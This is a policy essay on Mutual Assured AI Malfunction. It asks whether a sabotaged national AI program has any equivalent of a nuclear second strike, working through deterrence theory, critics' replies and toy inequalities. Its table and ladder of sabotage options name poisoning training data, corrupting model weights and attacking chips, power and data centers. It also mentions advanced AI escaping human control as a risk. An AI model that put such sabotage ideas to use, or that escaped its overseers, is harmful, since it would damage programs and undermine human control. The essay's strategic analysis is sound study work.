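# Whether a sabotaged national AI program has any equivalent of a survivable second strike

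## What a second strike did in nuclear deterrence, and what it means to disable an AI program

In nuclear strategy, a second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built forces, especially missile submarines, that no surprise attack could wipe out. The result was mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked first. A government that started a nuclear war could therefore expect its own country to be destroyed.

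Some of this thinking has since been applied to artificial intelligence (AI). The worry is that a state far enough ahead in AI could dominate all the others, and that they might sabotage its program to prevent this. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a 2025 proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. The name echoes MAD, but it is unclear how similar the two are. A country under nuclear attack can fire whatever missiles it has left. What can a country do once its AI program has been disabled, and would the prospect of that response have deterred the saboteur? The answer depends on what a second strike did for the nuclear powers, and it did several things at once.

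### Why owning the bomb did not deter

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the belief, held by most Western commentators in the late 1950s, that the nuclear balance would remain stable without effort because both sides had the bomb and neither would dare to use it. Wohlstetter worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US Air Force. One of his targets was the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere's example works only if the ten bombs reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, and still put the chance of a given bomber surviving an attack at about one in a million.

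Buying more bombers was a poor remedy. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single enemy missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one or better. He concluded that matching Soviet weapons type for type missed the point: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Similarly, when the economist Thomas Schelling considered a treaty limit on missiles in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he started from the number a country could expect to have left after the enemy had fired at them.

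Surviving was only part of it. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear, one after another:

1. **Peacetime operation.** The force has to run for years at a price the country can bear, without too many accidents and false alarms.
2. **Survival.** Enough of it has to come through the enemy's attack.
3. **Decision and communication.** Leaders have to decide to retaliate and get the order out, although the enemy may have jammed the radios and destroyed the communication centers.
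4. **Reach.** Bombers and missiles need the range to get to enemy territory.
5. **Penetration.** They have to pass the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. **Damage.** They have to destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation. By Wohlstetter's figures, five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Against good shelters the same result took about 60, and against deep rock shelters possibly more than a thousand.

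A second-strike force had to clear every one of these hurdles, and the weapons that did best at one tended to do badly at another. The Polaris submarine was hard to find and so likely to survive, but it was also hard to send orders to, and its small missiles had little room for decoys. An intelligent enemy would look for the weakest hurdle and choose the time and method of attack to exploit it. The attacker therefore faces less uncertainty than the defender, which is why Wohlstetter rejected the comforting idea that uncertainty deters everyone equally.

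### What surviving an attack achieved

The most familiar function of a second strike is to punish. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. A Soviet government that expected to lose fewer than that in a nuclear war might accept the loss if it thought that holding back would lead to something worse, such as defeat in a smaller war or an American attack. To deter that government, retaliation therefore had to be both likely and large compared with the risks it saw in holding back.

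A protected force also removes the advantage of surprise. Wohlstetter compared two powers, each able to destroy the other's retaliatory forces by striking first, to gunfighters in a Western. Whoever shoots first may walk away unhurt, and whoever waits will probably die, so each has reason to shoot even if neither wanted a fight. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analyzed this problem formally and examined whether a small initial chance of attack could multiply as each side came to fear what the other feared, even with both sides reasoning correctly. Forces that can survive an attack break this spiral because striking first would no longer disarm the other side.

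Either function can exist without the other. If both countries had a perfect air defense, Wohlstetter observed, neither could punish the other, but a surprise attack would be pointless anyway. The United States was about to create the opposite case by stationing Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces. The missiles could do terrible damage if fired first but would probably not survive a Soviet first strike. Wohlstetter thought that such weapons, with no protected force behind them, would suggest an intention to strike first and would be more likely to provoke a war than prevent one.

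The least discussed function of a survivable force is that it lets its owner wait. A government whose missiles can survive an attack has time to find out whether an alarm is real, while one that would lose its missiles unless it launched them within minutes has to act on whatever the radar shows. Wohlstetter connected this with the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers that had taken off on an ambiguous warning turned back unless they received a definite order to continue. If they had instead continued unless recalled, one broken radio during a false alarm could have started a war.

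Submarines and hardened missiles performed all of these functions together, so Cold War planners had little practical need to distinguish between the functions. No single piece of equipment obviously does the same for an AI program.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence theory has a standard distinction between punishment and denial, which *Beyond deterrence* (2023) credits to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. A state deters by punishment when it threatens to inflict harm far greater than anything the aggressor could win, and by denial when it makes an attack unlikely to succeed. For example, a country can threaten to bomb an invader's capital (punishment) or fortify its own border (denial).

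Punishment and denial have different weaknesses, according to a comparison that *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* (Yamashita) draws from Snyder's 1959 monograph. Punishment would do great harm, but it is less likely to happen because the state making the threat may be unwilling to carry it out, and an aggressor finds the harm hard to estimate in advance. With denial, the defender will almost certainly resist, but the damage is smaller and the aggressor can calculate it more easily. Snyder did not think the line between the two was perfectly sharp.

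Yamashita also gives a formula from the political scientist Alexander George for when deterrence is likely to hold:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the aggressor's cost, R is the damage from retaliation, and B is the benefit of the attack. In the formula, the aggressor gets B only if the defender does not retaliate, which has probability 1 − p. That is reasonable for a land grab, where the defender's response may drive the invader out. It fits sabotage badly, because a country that loses a year of AI progress does not regain it by retaliating.

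### The ladder of sabotage and the parts of an AI program

Sabotage, in this debate, covers any deliberate disabling of a rival's AI project, from covert tampering to missile strikes on data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, arranges the options as a ladder. The first step is espionage, which disables nothing but helps the attacker identify targets. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets. The last is broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes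 a similar ladder that runs from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

A national AI program has many parts, and an attacker can choose among them. The two works between them mention most of the following.

| Part of the program | How a rival could attack it |
|---|---|
| Chips | Make the processors fail more often, or destroy them |
| Sites | Attack a data center's cooling system, or bomb the building |
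| Power | Disrupt or destroy the power plants that supply the site |
| Model weights | Corrupt or delete the files |
| Training data | Plant misleading material in it |
| Code | Delete it, or tamper with the software that handles faulty chips |
| People | Recruit or extort insiders, or spy on staff |
| Suppliers | Interfere with the factories that make the chips |

Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), code and training data are all files. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, and an attacker who deletes them achieves little if the owner keeps a copy somewhere else. Corruption is worse, because an owner who does not notice it will copy the damage into the backups. Chips, buildings and power plants cannot be backed up like files, so someone has to repair or replace them. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats staff mostly as a way for attackers to get in,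 but a program also depends on what its staff know and may never have written down.

Disabling an AI program is a matter of degree. A bomber that has burned on the runway is gone, but an AI program after an attack might be only a week behind, or it might have lost its only large site and need years to recover. The attacker gains delay, and attacking some parts of the program may cause far more delay than attacking others. Reconstitution means restoring the program from surviving model copies, code, chips, sites and staff. A program counts as survivable if it can keep working after the strongest attack the rival can make, or if its owners can restore it in time to matter.

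### Two deterrence problems

Suppose country A is making a bid for AI dominance, and country B threatens to disable A's project if it goes much further. This is the situation MAIM describes. B's threat is mainly deterrence by denial, since A would be spending a fortune on something B is going to break. This report calls it denial by sabotage, because B uses the threat of sabotage to deter A's bid.

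Suppose that A is making no such bid, or that B cannot tell whether it is, and that B is considering sabotage anyway because a slower A would suit it. A now has to deter the sabotage, and needs a different means of doing so. It might make its program so robust that an attack would achieve little, which is denial by resilience, or it might threaten to retaliate. The question of a second strike arises in this situation, and solving the other deterrence problem does not automatically answer it.

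The two aims even conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case largely on how easy it is to disable an AI project, but a country that could dependably protect its program from sabotage would also be able to protect it during a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher find the same conflict in computer security, which in such a regime must be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on the program and sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would let states distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary commercial services and leave the commercial services alone. If inspections could do that reliably, the two aims would conflict much less.

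Sabotage also differs from a nuclear first strike in its target. A first strike targets the enemy's retaliatory weapons because the attacker fears them, while sabotage targets a project that is usually not the victim's means of retaliation. The victim still has its missiles, hackers, trade policy and allies afterward, so it has mostly cleared Wohlstetter's survival hurdle before any attack. The difficulty is in deciding whether to retaliate, since the victim has to establish that there was an attack, find out who made it, and then judge whether a ruined training run is worth a confrontation with another great power.

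But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to carefully bring AI into military command and control. If these systems depended on the same chips and data centers as a country's AI program, an attack on the program would also weaken the country's ability to respond. The more the country relied on such systems, the closer the situation would come to the gun duel.

### When sabotage pays

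A small inequality helps to keep these considerations in order. It is a device made for this discussion and comes from none of the works above. Sabotage pays if

V(D) > c + ρR

D is the number of months by which the attack delays the rival, and V(D) is what that delay is worth to the attacker. What the attacker spends or risks is c, which includes money, agents it may lose, and the method, since a trick the victim has seen may not work again. The chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates is ρ, and R is the harm the retaliation does. Unlike B in George's formula, V(D) is not multiplied by the chance of escaping retaliation, because the attacker benefits from the delay whether or not the victim retaliates.

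Suppose, with invented numbers, that a twelve-month delay is worth 100 to the attacker, the operation costs 10, and retaliation has a 0.3 chance of happening and would do 200 worth of harm. The right-hand side is then 70, so sabotage is worthwhile. If good backups and spare chips lower D by cutting the delay to five months, worth 40, sabotage is no longer worthwhile. The same is true if the delay stays at twelve months but the chance of retaliation rises to 0.5, which raises ρR to 100 and the right-hand side to 110.

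A fleet of nuclear-armed submarines both reduced the value of a surprise attack, which could no longer disarm the victim, and increased the harm the attacker could expect. A sabotaged AI program would need separate means to recover and to retaliate, because spare copies of a model don't harm the saboteur and a missile fired in revenge doesn't replace lost chips.

All four quantities are hard to estimate. The value of a delay need not grow in proportion to its length, and it depends heavily on timing. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of AI systems that take over AI research and speed it up tenfold, so that a decade of development takes a year. A rival that lost three months at that stage would lose thirty months of progress at the old pace. The chance of an answer, ρ, depends on whether the victim notices the attack, traces it and then chooses to respond. A nuclear strike is impossible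 to miss, but training runs vary so much even when nothing is wrong that an attacker could hope to pass off sabotage as bad luck. Bombing a data center is obviously an attack, so ρ, c and probably R all rise as the attacker climbs the ladder, and the attacker would want a longer delay in exchange.

The inequality also covers only one attacker at one moment. If the victim is considering its own attack, the value of striking first includes the losses the attacker would avoid by preventing that attack. V then depends on what each side believes about the other, so calculating it requires a two-player model.

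## The view that deterrence by sabotage needs no second strike

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the original MAIM paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They expected states to disable a rival's project before it became dangerous. Critics objected that the victim might be unable to retaliate reliably, or might not know whom to retaliate against. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied that neither problem matters, because MAIM works by preemption and does not need a second strike.

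MAIM relies on denial by sabotage, while MAD relies on punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which aimed to prevent a weapon and did not depend on Iran attacking first. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, also writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not have retaliatory strikes at its core.

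Another small inequality, again made up for this discussion, shows why attribution drops out as well. A bid for dominance pays if

(1 − q)W > K

Suppose success would be worth W = 1,000 to the bidder, trying costs K = 300, and q is the chance that somebody disables the project in time. The bid is worthwhile only if q is below 0.7. If two rivals each have an independent 50% chance of stopping the project, q is 0.75 and the bid is not worthwhile. For deterrence to work, the bidder does not need to know which rival would stop the project, and neither rival needs to punish the bidder afterward.

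The inequality also shows where the argument could fail. If success were worth 2,000, q would have to reach 0.85, and success is supposed to be worth an enormous amount. So sabotage has to be very likely to work, and much of the paper's argument is about why it would be.

### The quarrel over the comparison with MAD

Hendrycks and Khoja call it "unhelpful" to criticize MAIM for not meeting MAD's assumptions, which they say include rational leaders, a secure second strike and overwhelming arsenals. They note that MAD has succeeded even though reality has strained its assumptions in several ways. They also set MAIM a more modest goal than MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

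Hendrycks had already played down the analogy in a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), saying he had chosen the acronym largely to allude to MAD. But Hendrycks and colleagues invited the comparison by describing MAIM in their abstract as a regime resembling MAD, and they still write of a "retaliatory response" in their conclusion. On the most charitable reading, they mean a response to a bid for dominance, which is consistent with the later essay.

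Some examples from Hendrycks and Khoja fit the preemption argument less well. In the interview, Hendrycks said that China could take down an American power grid without much difficulty, but that the United States would probably do the same in return. He and Khoja also mention American generals who have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. This supports their point that deterrence can work without a precise red line (a threshold that triggers a response). But both examples involve deterrence by punishment, so they provide little evidence that a threat to disable a project would work without a threat of punishment.

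### Why rivals would not wait

The argument starts from the danger superintelligence would pose to everyone without it. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled it could threaten the survival of its rivals. If the state lost control, the AI itself could threaten everyone, including the state's allies. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for example, that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia.

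Much of the danger concerns nuclear second strikes. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that could make the oceans transparent to reveal missile submarines, track mobile launchers, or design an effective missile defense. A state with such tools might be able to attack a nuclear power and escape retaliation. MAIM has no second strike of its own, but it is partly an attempt to preserve the nuclear one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore present it as an addition to MAD, not a replacement. Nuclear arsenals would continue to deter nuclear war, while the threat of sabotage would hold back AI that could make those arsenals useless.

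*Superintelligence Strategy* also expects the danger to arrive quickly. It uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own and designing their successors. Hendrycks illustrated this with a company that has about 200 researchers and suddenly gains 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when their AI capabilities were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

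If they are right, the value of delaying a rival, V(D) in the earlier inequality, is close to the value of national survival, and hardly any retaliation short of nuclear war would outweigh it. A second strike might then be useless to a state making a bid for dominance, since a frightened rival would attack anyway.

Even people who take the possibility of attacks seriously can dispute this premise. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. AGI here means AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Its owner would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If the same were true of more capable systems,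 rivals would have longer to react, delaying the leader's program would be worth less to them, and the prospect of retaliation would matter more in their decisions.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue, on moral and legal grounds, that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and sabotaging the attempt is self-defense. They are responding to Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and several colleagues, who had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect norms to change as governments grasp what it could do. On this view, disabling a program is more like confiscating a weapon than committing aggression, so there is no reason to guarantee its owner the means to retaliate.

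### Why a bid would be hard to hide or protect

A state can only preempt a project it can find and reach. Hendrycks argued in the interview that nobody could now keep a project as secret as the Manhattan Project, because satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

Finding the building does not reveal what is running inside it, so the proposal also relies on espionage. Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence. He thought that a single unpatched flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would expose the internal discussions of most leading American AI companies, and that China could put pressure on some of their researchers through family members in China. He was less confident about American spying on China and said that the United States should get better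 at it. If one side sees much more than the other, the prospect of sabotage will not deter both equally.

Attackers would have several ways to disable the project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in sites too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja note that powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks considers missile strikes mostly unnecessary, since an attacker could disable the power plant that supplies the site. He wants data centers built away from cities so that an attack on one does not also cut off power to a large population.

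A state could try to protect its project by building underground despite the difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending a project against all of its weaknesses would take significant time and effort and make its owner much less competitive. The delay alone might deter a state in a race from building underground. If, hypothetically, an ordinary site took two years to build and a buried one took six, a competitor that built above ground could train several generations of models before the buried site was finished. Rivals would also have years to notice the excavation and decide how to respond.

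Hendrycks thought that information security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and might require companies to dismiss their Chinese staff and demand security clearances from everyone else. Companies that did this would lose much of their workforce and, as a result, their competitive position.

These arguments are about how much time and money racing states can spare, and they could weaken. A government that expected the contest to last a decade, or that cared more about keeping its program than about being first, might find a slow and expensive site worth having. David Abecassis, another critic, has also argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act once it had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. If a recursion proved too fast, they would want states to set earlier red lines with a wider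 margin of safety.

### Why the authors want projects to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep their AI programs vulnerable to sabotage. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defenses against each other's long-range missiles. A country with a good missile defense might have thought that it could strike first and intercept whatever missiles the enemy had left. By limiting these defenses, each government left its own people exposed to retaliation, which gave the other less reason to fear an attack.

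The authors apply the same reasoning to data centers. If a state buried its data centers and sealed off its laboratories, rivals would lose their cheap and limited ways of stopping a bid for dominance. They would still fear the bid, so they might turn to more violent means, or attack while they still could. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as drastic escalation. Other writers think that hardening would make sabotage less tempting and so reduce the danger.

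The ABM Treaty is a good precedent for leaving something vulnerable on purpose, but it restricted the defense of national territory and left each side free to hide missiles in submarines. MAIM leaves the AI project itself exposed and provides no protected force alongside it. That is sufficient to stop a dangerous project, but the treaty also helped make a first strike pointless for both sides, which MAIM does not do.

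Hendrycks also mentioned the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow one another to fly over their territory and take photographs. This precedent is relevant because a state that can see its rival is not about to leap ahead has less reason to attack out of fear of the unknown.

### What a disabled program can expect

If rivals cripple a state's AI project to stop its bid for dominance, the argument does not require that the state be able to retaliate or recover quickly. A recovery fast enough to resume the bid would defeat the purpose of the sabotage, and the rivals would have to attack again.

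Hendrycks and colleagues want the prospect of sabotage to produce a stalemate in which no state builds superintelligence alone, ideally without any sabotage taking place. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in Time, suggests that states may give up on unilateral power if they expect preemptive sabotage. In the original paper, the group denies advocating attacks, and in the interview Hendrycks described sabotage as a conditional threat. States would still compete in areas such as robotics, chips and drones, and might eventually develop superintelligence together, or with a clear agreement to share the benefits.

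Verification is supposed to follow the stalemate. States could check where AI chips are and let AI systems help to inspect data centers, so that spying and sabotage would gradually matter less. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to negotiate and a way to enforce an agreement. In this scheme, a state protects its AI program over the long run by showing rivals that the program is harmless.

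Rehman and colleagues had objected that a state that gives in to the threat stops its program and a state that defies the threat loses it, so a state loses about as much either way and may as well try. Their objection implies that K is small in the second inequality, because a state that would have lost the program anyway risks little by continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja give two answers. First, they do not believe that a state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. Second, they argue that threats would still be useful against a state that did, because it would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might switch to less risky methods. It would also reveal its intentions by refusing inspections and ignoring smaller attacks, after which others could consider "sober next steps". The essay does not specify those steps. At this point, however,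 the argument relies on escalation against a determined opponent, so it matters again how that opponent might respond.

### Attacks that the argument leaves open

The case for doing without a second strike is strongest in the situation it was meant for, where rivals correctly identify and stop a bid for dominance. It is much weaker when the target is an ordinary program. A state might mistake a commercial training run for a recursion, or might know that the run was harmless and attack anyway to slow a competitor. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the race for superintelligence in general and expect inspections and agreed red lines to reduce the risk. Those measures may help with honest mistakes, but they would not stop a state that attacked for advantage and expected to get away with it. Attribution hardly matters for stopping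 a bid for dominance, but it matters here because a victim has to identify its attacker to punish it.

Another gap is that the attacker may keep racing. If country B cripples country A's project and then begins its own recursion, B gains a monopoly. On this view, A or some third country would sabotage B in turn. That could work, but only if A could still sabotage B after losing its own AI program and before B finished.

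Stokes's 2026 report recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes a passage in which he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, though some coverage presented him as an advocate of bombing. He also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. But none of his nine main recommendations would have the United States stop its own work on AGI, and one is to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Under MAIM, by contrast, an American bid for dominance would be as exposed to sabotage as a Chinese one. If the United States did intervene while American companies carried on, China would have to rely on whatever means it still had to stop them.

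## The view that without assured retaliation each side is tempted to sabotage first

Several critics of MAIM think the lack of assured retaliation matters a great deal, because a state that cannot count on being able to retaliate has reason to sabotage its rival first, and the rival has the same reason. The critics often mix this argument with separate objections that would apply even if every state could retaliate.

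### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make MAD work and ask whether MAIM shares them.

| What makes MAD work | Their verdict on AI |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Missing: AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Missing: a state could hide its project, or rivals could misjudge it |
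| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The ability to retaliate survives the attack | Uncertain: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Retaliation succeeds | Uncertain: sabotage might fail, or the owner might rebuild |
| Owners are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | Uncertain: an advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand all this | Missing: governments do not yet operate by MAIM's rules |

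Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers is about unclear red lines and poor visibility. Both would make it harder to police a rival's AI, whether or not anyone could retaliate.

The two features about retaliation concern different events. Wildeford and Delaney ask whether a country could still retaliate just after a rival attacked it with advanced AI. They also ask whether retaliation would succeed, but here the retaliation is the sabotage itself, carried out in response to a bid for dominance. They doubt it would succeed because cyberattacks may not stop a project completely and its owner could rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. Spreading training over many sites would also leave attackers without a single target.

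Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preemption, which is a fair answer to the doubt about survival. It does not answer the doubt about whether sabotage would succeed, because preemption has to succeed too. If sabotage usually fails, MAIM is undermined as much as MAD would be if most missiles missed.

### The hair trigger

The best-known warning comes from three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They expected MAIM to produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr quotes and restates the argument in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The argument is that neither side would know when the other's project had reached the critical point, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the potential for misreading would be very high.

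Poor visibility into a rival's program does not by itself push a government to act on the first alarm. The nuclear powers had false alarms too, but they could wait to find out whether an attack was real because their submarines could still retaliate afterward. A government watching a rival's AI project has no such reserve. If it waits and the alarm was real, it may never get another chance to act.

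Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival's dominance would do a government 1,000 units of harm, and that an attack would certainly prevent it but do the government 60 units of harm. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the government thinks there is more than a 6% chance that the rival is about to succeed. If the government had a dependable way to respond even after the rival had succeeded, and this reduced the harm from the rival's dominance to 200, the threshold would rise to 30%. With no better intelligence, the government would then have reason to hold off at probabilities between 6% and 30%, where it would otherwise have attacked.

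The comparison with Wohlstetter's gunfighters is imperfect because the victim of sabotage is not disarmed and might sabotage the attacker's program in return. Striking first is most tempting when it would delay the victim long enough for the attacker to finish first and win the race.

Mazarr thinks peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, and that MAIM would instead make the threat of first strikes permanent. He would rather the two countries promise not to preempt each other and make their programs hard to disable.

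Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the instability comes from the race for superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and military hackers would prepare attacks on them anyway, since that is their job even when much less is at stake.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger, because nothing in the 6% calculation depends on a government having adopted a doctrine. But a doctrine could change the numbers. The shift in norms they expect would reduce the diplomatic harm an attacker suffers, and if the attacker's losses fell from 60 to 20, the threshold would fall to 2%. Inspections would help by showing that most projects were harmless, so that fewer came near the threshold. However, the threat of sabotage is supposed to come first and push states toward inspections, so there would be a period with more acceptance of sabotage and little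 verification. The critics' warning applies best to that period.

### How the winner escapes the threat

Rehman and his colleagues also argued that a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked. It could then prevent the attack and so block its rival's whole strategy.

Of all the critics' arguments, this one depends most directly on the lack of a second strike. A country's submarines can still retaliate after the country has been devastated, whereas the threat of sabotage ends once the targeted AI project succeeds. The state running the project only has to withstand sabotage until then, so it has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Its rival cannot tell exactly when the project will succeed, so it has a reason to sabotage it well before then.

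If the final stage takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, rivals would have time to intervene. Wildeford and Delaney think that even nuclear powers that fell behind in AI could probably protect their nuclear systems well enough to keep a credible second strike. The political scientist James Fearon likewise argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from even a superintelligent opponent, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If so, the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the winner could block sabotage, and would have much less reason to panic.

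A finance researcher, David Tan, has modeled a related temptation, which is to deploy an unsafe AI before the rival does. In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players race to deploy AGI. It is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser in the simplest version. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player D. Deployment costs I. The expected payoffs are:

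Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster harms both players equally, so it cancels out when one payoff is subtracted from the other, leaving πV − I. Suppose V is 1,000, π is 0.5, D is 5,000 and I is 100. The player who deploys expects to lose 2,100, and the player who comes second expects to lose 2,500. If D doubles, the losses become 4,600 and 5,000, so deploying first is still better by 400. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

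Tan finds that a deposit that only the player who deploys would forfeit does discourage early deployment. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 400 would be enough. Reliable retaliation would be a penalty of this kind, but only if the winner could not use its new AI to avoid it.

The model contains no sabotage, so it is no basis for concluding that states would attack each other's programs. It also assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the first player waits. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the danger from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The result therefore depends on whether anyone can still stop the race, which MAIM is meant to do.

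### Whether halting costs as much as being hit

The RAND researchers had objected that a state loses its program either way, and Abecassis also doubted that an attack would harm a determined state enough to stop it from racing.

Suppose a state's AI program is worth 300 to it, and winning the race would gain it 1,000. If the state halts, it loses the 300 for certain. If it races and there is a 95% chance of sabotage, its expected result is 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 300, a loss of 235. Racing is still the better choice, and would be at any chance of sabotage short of certainty, because sabotage would take away only what the state would lose by halting.

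If sabotage came with punishment that added another 100 of harm, the expected loss from racing would be 330, and halting would then be better. A nuclear second strike works the same way, since a country that attacks loses the cities it would have kept by refraining.

The calculation also changes if a state loses little by halting. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so a state that complied could keep the rest of its AI industry. If it lost only 50 by complying, a chance of sabotage above about 81% would deter it without any further punishment. This seems to me the best answer to the objection, but it works only if a state can give up the dangerous part of its program separately. Abecassis doubts that it can, because AI tends to improve at many things at once. For example, a model built to be very good at programming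 will probably also be useful for AI research.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that escalating threats would at least slow and redirect a state that ignored them. This is a more modest claim than deterrence, because the state would still be racing and its rivals would eventually have to decide whether to attack in earnest.

### From delay to punishment

Abecassis tested the proposal against a checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He drew on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence and arrived at seven conditions:

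1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It can credibly carry out its threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm is greater than the possible gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis considers the failure to meet the first three conditions the biggest problem, but the fourth and sixth are more relevant to retaliation. He thinks sabotage would only delay a project, because developers who discovered a corrupted training run could return to an earlier saved version. A delay matters little to a state that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds, or fears that a rival will. To discourage such a state, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This would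 shift the threat from denial to punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to escalate out of control.

He gives a second argument for the same conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But a state that cannot see into a project needs inspections to know when to threaten it. It could instead threaten other targets until the rival allowed inspections, but the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

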